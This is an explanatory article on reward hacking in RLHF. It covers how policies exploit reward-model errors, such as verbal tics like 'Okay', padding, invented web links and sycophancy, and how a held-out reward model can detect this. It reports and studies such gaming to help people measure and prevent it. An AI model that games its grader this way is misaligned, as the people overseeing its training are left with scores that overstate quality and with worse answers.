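# Using held-out reward models to test whether a language model exploits its reward model

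## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Developers want language models to give helpful answers and write good stories, but no program can measure either quality. They usually collect people's judgements of sample responses, train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and use it to grade the language model's output during training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that the grade can rise while the responses get no better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give an example from October 2026. They trained a language model to reply as a counsellor would, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences, and the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.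 One such opening is harmless, as they point out, but starting most replies that way is a verbal tic.

The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here, an action is a whole response to a prompt.

### From preferences to a score

Before training a language model against a reward model, developers take a network that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on written examples, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the foundational recipe. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 such examples, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

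The next step is to collect preference data. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks whether it is easier to write a good example or to choose between two. Most people would rather choose between such poems than write one. Raters can also rank longer lists. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. These pairs are much less useful than 36 separate judgements because they share a prompt, and Lambert notes that naively shuffling such pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit.

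The reward model is usually another language model with a small extra layer on top. It takes the prompt and the response as input, and the extra layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word) into a single number, r. Anthropic's papers call this network a preference model.

To get from "the rater chose A" to a number, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

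P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of two points would make it 88%, a gap of three 95%, and equal scores 50%. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, because the prediction depends only on the gap between them. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the prediction unchanged.

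The reward model's training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The less probable the model considered the choice, the more training adjusts the gap between the two scores. If the rater chose A, training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and if the rater chose B, it narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data because further passes make the model more likely to memorise it.

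They then test the reward model on pairs they held out of training. The standard measure is accuracy, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) defines as the fraction of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. The counselling reward model reached about 78%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The shortfall presumably reflects both noise in the raters' choices and error in the model.

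### Training the policy on the score

The raters are no longer involved at this stage. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

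Suppose four replies to a patient score 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.7, and only the last one begins with "Okay". The average is 1.2, so the last reply is 0.5 above it, and the update makes that reply more likely. Because the score applies to the whole reply, the update raises the probability of everything in it, including "Okay", whether the word raised the score or just happened to appear in a good answer. Over many prompts, these coincidences should average out, but if the reward model gives a small bonus for the word, the language model will learn to use it more often.

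Left to itself, this procedure would follow the score anywhere. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's response to it, and β is a number the developer picks. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, compute the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy and under a frozen copy of the starting model, and subtract the second from the first. The average of these differences estimates the divergence, which is zero when the two models have identical output distributions. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much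 it can change to raise its score.

The penalty is needed because the starting model already writes sensible text, and the score alone gives the policy no reason to keep doing so. Lambert writes that when runs go wrong, the policy may repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Such text is very improbable under the starting model, and this form of the divergence penalizes improbable text most heavily.

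The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the change is an improvement, and it is very small for a small habit. For example, a policy might go from beginning 1% of its replies with "Okay" to 60%, with nothing else about the replies changed. The divergence is about 2.1 (in natural logarithms), so at a β of 0.05 the penalty is about a tenth of a point per reply. If the reward model gives a bonus of half a point for the word, the average gain is nearly three times the penalty. These numbers are invented, but Baldo and colleagues also used a KL term in their real run, and the openings still spread.

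### Exploits and over-optimisation

An exploit is a behaviour that raises a grader's score without improving the response by the standard the grader is meant to measure. The research literature mostly calls this reward hacking. Neither term implies that the policy intends anything. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of a mistake in the reward model. Lambert's examples range from long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones to strings of rare tokens that trigger a quirk in the reward model.

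Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better responses. Early in a run, score and quality usually rise together, because the reward model is right often enough. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then drops. Baldo and colleagues saw this in both creative writing and counselling. With only a reward model to train against, their story-writing policy peaked at 58.9 out of 100 on an outside benchmark and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while its reward-model score kept rising. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark figures call for a little caution because another language model does the marking, but anyone can check the repetition by counting.

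In *Lecture 9*, Lambert argues that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation, and so differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those but badly on fresh examples of the same task. Testing it on fresh examples therefore exposes the problem. An over-optimised policy still earns high scores on prompts it has never seen, because it has learned which kinds of response the reward model scores highly, but those scores no longer reliably indicate quality.

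The reward model need not have overfitted either. Its accuracy of about 78% may hold up on any number of new pairs from the same source. But such a test draws pairs at random, whereas the policy's training favours responses that score highly. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the errors average out to zero. A response picked at random has an expected error of zero, but the highest-scoring of sixteen has a positive expected error, because a response gets to the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the standard deviation of the errors is half that of quality, then on average a fifth of the top response's lead over the average score is error. The policy's training repeats this selection at every step. In the runs by Baldo and colleagues, the policy wrote 512 responses a step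 for 200 steps, over 100,000 in all, while the counselling reward model had learned from some 30,000 samples. A scoring mistake too rare to noticeably affect the measured accuracy therefore has many chances to occur, and once a response benefits from it, the policy learns to produce more like it.

But selection alone inflates the score without lowering quality. In the bell-curve example, four fifths of the lead is real, so a policy that kept selecting would keep improving, though more slowly than its score rises. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as training proceeds. They can, because the policy changes which responses the reward model has to judge. The story-writing reward model learned from people's preferences over stories, and it is unlikely that nearly all of those stories were galactic. As the policy drifts towards responses unlike any the raters saw, the reward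 model has to extrapolate, and its accuracy on the old test pairs doesn't show how well it does so.

Lambert perhaps separates measurement from generalisation a little too sharply. In the same lecture, he lists three sources of error taken from a 2023 talk by the researcher John Schulman: the reward model cannot fit people's preferences exactly, the policy trains too hard against the reward model, and the reward model overfits its training set. Because of this overfitting, some of the errors a policy exploits may well depend on which pairs the raters happened to label, and a reward model trained on other pairs might not share them.

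### Other graders

Some graders are verifiers rather than reward models. A verifier is a program that checks a response against a fixed criterion, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for code. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiers as the current standard for training in mathematics and coding, and say that they allow much longer training than reward models do.

A learned grader is any grader that is a trained model, including reward models and ordinary language models acting as judges. A developer gives a judge the question, the candidate answers, and roughly the instructions a human rater would get, then prompts it for a verdict.

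A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often specific to one prompt, that a language-model judge applies to a response. Rubrics can be used for tasks that no verifier can check, but Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include.

Counselling and fiction have no verifier. Reading the responses can reveal an exploit, but it is slow, and a habit like saying "Okay" looks innocent until the reader has seen it many times. It is quicker to score the policy's responses with a second reward model that was not used in the training, as Bai and colleagues did in 2022 after splitting their preference data in half. However, the second model also learned from people comparing pairs of responses, so it may have picked up the same mistakes as the first and fail to detect a policy that exploits them.

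## Errors of one reward model and errors that reward models share

Whether a held-out reward model makes the same mistakes as the training reward model depends on where those mistakes came from. Write the score that reward model i gives to a response as

R_i = T + S + E_i

Reward model i's score for a response is T + S + E_i, where T is the response's true quality, S is the shared error, and E_i is the error specific to model i. Shared error is the amount by which reward models built in the same way tend to misjudge the response. If we collected preference data many times, from the same kind of raters on the same kind of prompts, and trained a new reward model on each dataset, the models' average score for the response would be T + S. E_i is model i's score minus that average. Model-specific errors therefore cancel out over many models, but S can still be large. All these quantities need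 a common scale, with zero at the starting policy's average, because raw scores have no natural zero.

Much of E comes from having too few examples. Suppose that, by chance, the better counselling reply opened with "Okay" in a few dozen more pairs than it would in a larger sample. The reward model may then give the word a small bonus, and another sample of pairs would favour some other word. More data reduces such errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. Label noise also adds to E, since a rater torn between two equally good poems picks one more or less at random and the reward model treats the pick as a real preference. Random initialisation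 adds to E too, because the extra layer that produces the score starts from random weights, so two training runs can produce different reward models.

Shared error is the error that would remain even with more data of the same kind. If psychologists overvalue replies that begin by acknowledging the patient, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to overvalue those replies too. Gao and colleagues mention raters who choose what only appears to match their intent, and cite an experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. Gaps in the prompts can also cause shared error. If nobody collected comparisons on bereavement, all the reward models have to extrapolate to it from other subjects, and if they all start from the same base model, they may extrapolate in the same way.

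Whether an error counts as shared or model-specific depends on how developers build the second model. If they reuse the labelled pairs and change only the random seed, both models learn the accidental bonus for "Okay", so it counts as shared. If they collect new pairs from the same raters, the bonus becomes model-specific. Using new raters would also make some of the original raters' biases model-specific, though presumably not the biases that most people have.

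### What selection does to each part

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model than reinforcement learning, which is hard to capture in a formula. It draws n responses to a prompt from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest R_1. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. But when they plotted true quality against the reward model's score, the two methods looked fairly similar. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable stand-in for reinforcement learning when working out what happens to the errors.

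Assume that T, S, E_1 and E_2 are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that both reward models have the same error variance. The standard deviation of a score is then

sd(R) = √(var T + var S + var E)

Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (about 0.85 for n = 3 and 1.77 for n = 16). The winning response has an expected R_1 of m·sd(R).

When a sum of independent normal parts is high, each part contributes on average in proportion to its variance. Gao and colleagues prove this for a score made of quality plus noise. The winner's expected true quality is therefore its expected score, m·sd(R), multiplied by var T/var R, which simplifies to m·var T/sd(R).

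Now score the same response with a fresh reward model, R_2. The response brings its T and its S along, so both count again. E_2 had no influence on which response won, and its expected value is still zero. The three expected gains are:

- on the training reward model: m·sd(R)
- on a fresh reward model: m·(var T + var S)/sd(R)
- in true quality: m·var T/sd(R)

In every row, n = 16, var T = 1, and the errors have a total variance of 1. The rows differ only in how much of the error is shared.

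| Error variance | Gain on R_1 | Gain on R_2 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All model-specific | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half and half | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| All shared | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

In every row, half of the apparent improvement is error. When all the error is model-specific, the fresh model's average equals the true gain, even though R_2 is no more accurate than R_1, because the two models are wrong about different responses. When all the error is shared, the fresh model's average equals the inflated figure. In the middle row, using the fresh model removes half of the inflation.

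The difference between the gains on R_1 and R_2 is m·var E/sd(R), and S does not appear in the numerator. A difference of zero is therefore consistent both with two perfect reward models and with two that make the same errors. The correlation between the two scores does not distinguish these cases either, because it equals (var T + var S)/var R, and var T and var S cannot be separated using the scores alone.

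Adding more reward models has the same limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) suggests combining several imperfect measures of one goal, partly because averaging reduces variance. In the half-and-half case, selecting by the average of a very large number of reward models would remove E and raise the true gain from 1.25 to 1.44. The gain measured by that average would still be 2.16, as would the gain measured by another reward model of the same kind.

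Under these assumptions, choosing the best of more samples multiplies all three gains by the same factor, so the fresh model would be exactly as reliable as before. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, for which m is only about 4.3. All three gains would then be about 2.4 times those in the table.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, all of it due to error.

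The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but the reduction is smaller than the paper first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the results of a faulty simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

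This matters for a policy in training because var T is the variance in quality among the policy's own responses to a prompt. If training makes those responses more alike in quality while the reward model's errors stay the same size, selection depends increasingly on error. If var T falls to 0.25 and the error variance is 1, only a fifth of the highest-scoring response's lead in score reflects better quality.

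Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which starts from the value expected of such options in general and moves only part of the way towards the estimate. In the example with sixteen responses, the right correction is to halve the winning score, but a developer has to know the size of the errors to work that out. A second reward model provides part of the correction. Its correlation with the first is 0.75 in the half-and-half case, and multiplying 2.50 by 0.75 gives 1.87, the same score that the fresh model gives directly. Correcting for the error that the two models share requires other information.

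The curse means that the winner is, on average, worse than its score predicts, but it may still be the best choice available. In the formula, m·var T/sd(R) grows with n, so true quality never falls. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality rose and then fell, so they concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

### Errors with heavy tails

Reward model errors may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

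Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and it needs a score of 10 to win. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A response of quality 0 needs an error of 10, while a response of quality 3, which about one in 740 reaches, needs an error of only 7. If the error has the same distribution as quality, an error above 7 is more than a hundred billion times as likely as one above 10, so the winner will probably be good. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 7 is only about three times as likely as one above 10. That does not make up for the rarity of good responses, so the winner will probably be an ordinary response with a huge error.

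*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting responses that score above a threshold, when the reward model's errors are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality may rise at first, but it falls back to the starting policy's average as the threshold keeps rising.

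The KL penalty offers no protection here. With the same power law, one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produced such responses one time in a thousand would raise its average score by more than a point, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Producing errors above a million one time in a million would also add more than a point, with a divergence of about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

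El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, propose a rough limit on selection. If the errors follow a power law, they suggest keeping at least the top 49% when the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, and at least the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. Best-of-sixteen keeps the top 6%, which is stricter than either limit. The correlation between R_1 and T in the table above is only 0.71, and at that level the rule would permit no selection.

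Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for token strings that the larger model would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add over 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

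This is decent evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models. It is weaker evidence about other models, and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think quality fell because the assumption that error is independent of quality does not hold.

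### Errors that depend on the response

A reward model's error may not be independent of the response's quality. If a response has limited room, flattery takes up space that could have gone to the answer, so the flattery that earns undeserved points also makes the response worse. A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that earlier theoretical work had already shown how pursuing one goal can harm another, and that quality does not fall without limit when error is independent of it.

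A simple correlation between quality and error is not enough to produce a rise followed by a fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the bell-curve case by letting the two have a covariance c. Among responses that score above a high threshold, expected quality is then roughly the threshold multiplied by

(var T + c) / (var T + var error + 2c)

This is negative only if c is below −var T, which cannot happen under the assumption that quality varies more than error does. Without that assumption, the formula allows quality to fall, but it would fall from the beginning. A reward model that caused this would pick the worse response more often than the better one, and its developers would notice as soon as they measured its accuracy.

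For quality to rise and then fall, the errors have to behave differently for different responses. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the scores of responses within one standard deviation of average quality are noisy and all other scores are exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tails are light. Yet under strong selection the winner is almost always a middling response with a large positive error, however many excellent responses the policy writes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the scores of bad responses have the thickest tails, selection can drive quality down without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance for every response.

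In the second case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, large errors occur mostly on low-quality responses, and selection drives quality to its minimum. Quality reaches that minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to the usual advice to worry about heavy tails. One therefore cannot predict from the shape of the tail how much harm optimisation will do without also knowing which responses the errors fall on.

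### Responses unlike the preference data

Reward models for language models are most likely to make large errors on responses that nobody compared. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If raters always preferred longer answers, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any the raters saw. They expect this kind of failure to be the main cause of the falls in quality in their experiments.

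Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a reward model's accuracy differs between responses that its preference data supports and responses that it doesn't. They trained a model to predict the next token in the preference data, and called a response unsupported if it contained any token to which that model gave no probability in its context. They then paired responses that a policy produced during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. A gold reward model, which stands in for human raters in a simulated experiment, decided which response in each pair was better. On supported responses, the training reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time, about as often as on ordinary test pairs. On unsupported responses, it agreed 58.10% of the time, not far above the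 50% expected by chance. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

A held-out reward model trained on the same kind of data has the same gaps. Dai and colleagues warn that all the reward models in a group may err in the same direction on unfamiliar responses. The invented example below assumes instead that each model's score on such responses is an independent guess, and it shows what scores the held-out model would give.

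In a hypothetical example, 99% of a policy's responses are familiar, with a quality variance of 1, a model-specific error variance of 1 and no shared error. The other 1% are of some unfamiliar kind, and all have a true quality of −3. Reward models cannot assess their quality, and the scores they give these responses are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3. We then keep only responses that score above some threshold on R_1.

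| R_1 above | Responses that pass | Unfamiliar share | Average R_2 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 25 | 5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 310 | 28% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,500 | 70% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 4,200 | 95% | 0.1 | −2.7 |

True quality rises and then falls well below its starting point of about zero, even though no distribution here has heavy tails. Unfamiliar responses get selected because their scores are more widely scattered, so more of them land at the top. The held-out score eventually falls too, and by the last row it is about seven points below the average training score, which is a clear sign of trouble. But it still rises slightly after quality starts to fall, and it never drops below zero. By the definition of S, consistently scoring bad responses as average is itself a shared error, here of three points, even though the individual guesses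 are unrelated.

Suppose instead that the unfamiliar responses are excellent, with a true quality of +3, perhaps because the policy has found a kind of story that no rater had seen. Every figure for R_2 in the table would stay the same, but true quality in the last row would be about +3. A low held-out score on such responses shows only that the two reward models disagree, and somebody has to read the stories to find out whether they are good.

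## Testing a policy with a reward model trained on held-out preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic ran this test in 2022. Bai and colleagues had about 140,000 comparisons between two chatbot replies. In about two thirds of them, crowdworkers had asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the rest, they had tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained policies against one of the reward models, and scored the policies with both.

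The experiments used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against a reward model with 52 billion parameters. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout its training, giving 49 pairings of policy and held-out reward model per set.

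The two scores always agreed closely at first, but later the held-out score was lower. In the main example, this gap appeared after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues think it probably means the policy had over-optimised the training reward model. They plot the gap but don't quantify it.

They also conclude that larger reward models are more robust. The best evidence comes from comparing the two sets of runs, which shows that policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the largest held-out model. They also point out that larger held-out models separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply, but a reward model that is better at judging quality is not necessarily harder to exploit. Nearly all the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, which put small policies at a disadvantage because their replies were unfamiliar to every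 reward model. Some of the runs also became unstable and ended early.

The policies in these runs could write at most 32 tokens per reply, about two dozen words, while the project's other runs allowed 128. The 32-token limit leaves little room for padding, one of the most common exploits, so the gap could well be larger for a policy that writes full-length answers.

Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in correlated ways. In a likely example from their data, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Both halves of the data presumably contain such choices, so a policy that learned to invent links would score higher on both reward models.

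### Asking people to compare snapshots

Bai and colleagues consider it rigorous to check a policy by saving snapshots of it during training and having people compare them. A crowdworker chats with two snapshots at once and picks the better reply at every turn. The wins and losses give each snapshot an Elo rating, as in chess. Reward-model scores convert directly to Elo ratings, at about 174 Elo points per point of score, because both predict how often one side wins.

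They made this comparison with a policy from a later stage of the project. In the crowdworkers' judgment, the policy improved, but by significantly less than its reward model predicted. One possible reason is that the reward model scored the policy's replies inaccurately. Another is that preferences may not be additive. If B beats A by two points and C beats B by two points, C may still beat A by less than four. The conditions also differed, because in training the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had written, while with the crowdworkers the two snapshots wrote all of the chatbot's replies.

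To separate these causes, the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' actual conversations. This removed a significant part of the discrepancy, though they give no percentage. Counting only which response in each pair scored higher, not by how much, changed little. The remaining discrepancy is presumably mostly reward-model error.

A held-out reward model that scores replies to the same earlier conversations would not detect the part of the error that came from the change in conditions. It is also unclear how much of the remaining error it would have detected, because the crowdworkers judged a different policy from those in the split-data experiment, and the reward model in this comparison was the one used to train the policy.

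Human comparison is slow, especially when the differences are small. If one snapshot wins 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 judgements to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points. Dai and colleagues say that people also find it hard to give a single response a consistent numerical score. When they tested their method without a simulated rater, they had to compute win rates between checkpoints and fit Elo ratings to them.

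People can also prefer behavior that exploits the reward model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with nearly anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, the slides for his Lecture 9, that people who tried the update in A/B tests had preferred it to the old model. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

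### A simulated standard of quality

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgement by using a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

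They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-n, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Quality then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. With the formula for reinforcement learning, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the values of α and β. That formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

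Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so quality peaked later and higher. That agrees with Anthropic's finding about size. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence and with nearly the same gap between training score and gold score.

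This gap differs from the train-test gap because the gold model defines quality in the simulation, so its score reveals every error in the training reward model, including errors that another small model would share. In the notation of the previous section, the gap to the gold model reflects S + E, while the gap to a held-out model reflects only E. A researcher could therefore use the simulation to check the held-out test, by training a second small model on other gold-labelled pairs and measuring how much of the fall in gold score it detects.

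The simulation leaves out the errors that human raters make. Gao and colleagues also warn that their results may not transfer to real raters because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Unlike human raters, the gold model and the models trained to imitate it are all networks of the same family.

### Running the test

The first step is to split the data in half, keeping everything from the same prompt or conversation together. In Anthropic's data, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, so shuffling individual comparisons would put parts of one conversation in both halves. Both reward models could then learn the same accidental pattern from that conversation, and the test would not reveal it.

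Splitting the data by rater as well keeps each person's quirks out of the other half. About 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data, so if the split ignores raters, both reward models learn mostly from the same people. The drawback of splitting by rater is that genuine differences in taste also widen the gap between the two models' scores, and those differences could be large with only about ten main raters in each half. Running the test with and without the split by rater gives an idea of how much they contribute. The prompts used to test the policy should come from neither half.

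The two reward models should have the same size and the same training recipe. Otherwise the held-out score may rise more slowly because the held-out model is worse at telling good responses from bad ones. Anthropic's smallest held-out models had this problem, and anyone who used one of them alone could have mistaken its lower accuracy for exploitation of the training model. Evaluators should also test both models on a third set of labelled pairs to confirm that they are about equally accurate.

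Next, the scores need a common scale. Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples. This gives the models a common zero, but their units can still differ. If one model's scores are spread 25% wider than the other's, every gain on it looks 25% bigger. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average to zero and rescaled each small model's scores to fit the gold model's preferences as closely as possible. With human data, a developer can rescale the scores by fitting one multiplier per reward model on the third set of pairs.

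The developer can instead report a predicted win rate. For each prompt, the developer takes one response from the trained policy and one from the starting policy, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference in their scores, and averages the results. This stops a few extremely high scores from dominating the average. But large gains are hard to tell apart because their win rates are all close to 100%. Gains of three and four points, for example, become win rates of about 95% and 98%. If the policy has moved far from the starting policy, it is better to report the gain as well.

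Swapping the halves helps catch any remaining difference between the two reward models. Suppose neither has been exploited, but model B's scores run 20% smaller than model A's. A policy trained against A gains 2.0 points on A and 1.6 on B, an apparent gap of 0.4. An equally good policy trained against B gains 1.6 on B and 2.0 on A, a gap of −0.4. The two gaps average to zero, which is the correct result when neither model has been exploited. If both gaps are positive, a difference in scale cannot fully explain them.

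Repeating the runs with other random seeds shows how much the gap varies by chance. Using more test prompts makes each average more precise but doesn't reduce the random variation between reward models or between training runs. The best check is to repeat the split itself, training two new reward models and a new policy each time.

The last step is to plot the gap at each checkpoint against the KL divergence, so that the developer compares runs by how far the policy has moved rather than by number of training steps. The square root of the divergence is usually more convenient. A small change to the policy alters the average score in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the divergence in proportion to its square, because the divergence starts at its minimum of zero. The score should therefore rise in a roughly straight line against the square root, as Bai and colleagues found for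 much of training. A straight line makes it easy to see where the held-out score starts to fall below it. For comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, the training score is a better horizontal axis than the divergence.

A positive gap can appear even while the policy's responses improve, because selecting for high training scores inflates those scores. It is more worrying if the held-out score levels off or falls while the training score keeps climbing. Even then, average scores don't show what the policy is doing, so somebody should read the responses on which the two reward models differ most. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) flags responses unlike the training data using a similar measure, the standard deviation of scores from several reward models trained on different data splits or with different seeds.

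### What halving the data costs

Each reward model in the test learns from half of the available preferences. For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fit reward-model accuracy with

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Taking the logarithms as natural, halving D costs about one percentage point. By the same formula, a reward model would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for it.

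One point sounds cheap, but accuracy is an imperfect guide to what happens when a policy trains against the reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out what accuracy would predict if quality and error were independent and followed bell curves. They solve their equations numerically, but there is also an exact formula:

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

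Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, which is higher than agreement with noisy raters. A reward model with 75% accuracy gives a real share of 50%, as in the first table of the previous section. At 74% accuracy the real share is 47%, so losing one point of accuracy lowers it by about three points.

To test whether accuracy predicts outcomes in practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different proportion of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 pairings. They then optimised an 8-billion-parameter policy against each imperfect model and measured the fraction of the achievable gain in gold-model score that the policy obtained. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning,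 where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the outcomes perfectly.

Wen and colleagues call this a weak correlation, which seems harsh. Their main objection, that reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results, is more convincing. When the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels, quality hardly fell however hard they optimised with best-of-n. When it was one trained on 15% flipped labels, quality fell for nearly all of the other reward models. The experiment also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because its reward models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, while real ones differ in many other ways.

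Choosing better test pairs helps somewhat. Accuracy predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning best when each pair contained a highly ranked response and a middling one, presumably because a trained policy writes mostly highly ranked responses. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67.

Measuring reward models' accuracy cannot replace the held-out test, because two models that each rank 75% of preference pairs correctly may make the same mistakes or different ones.

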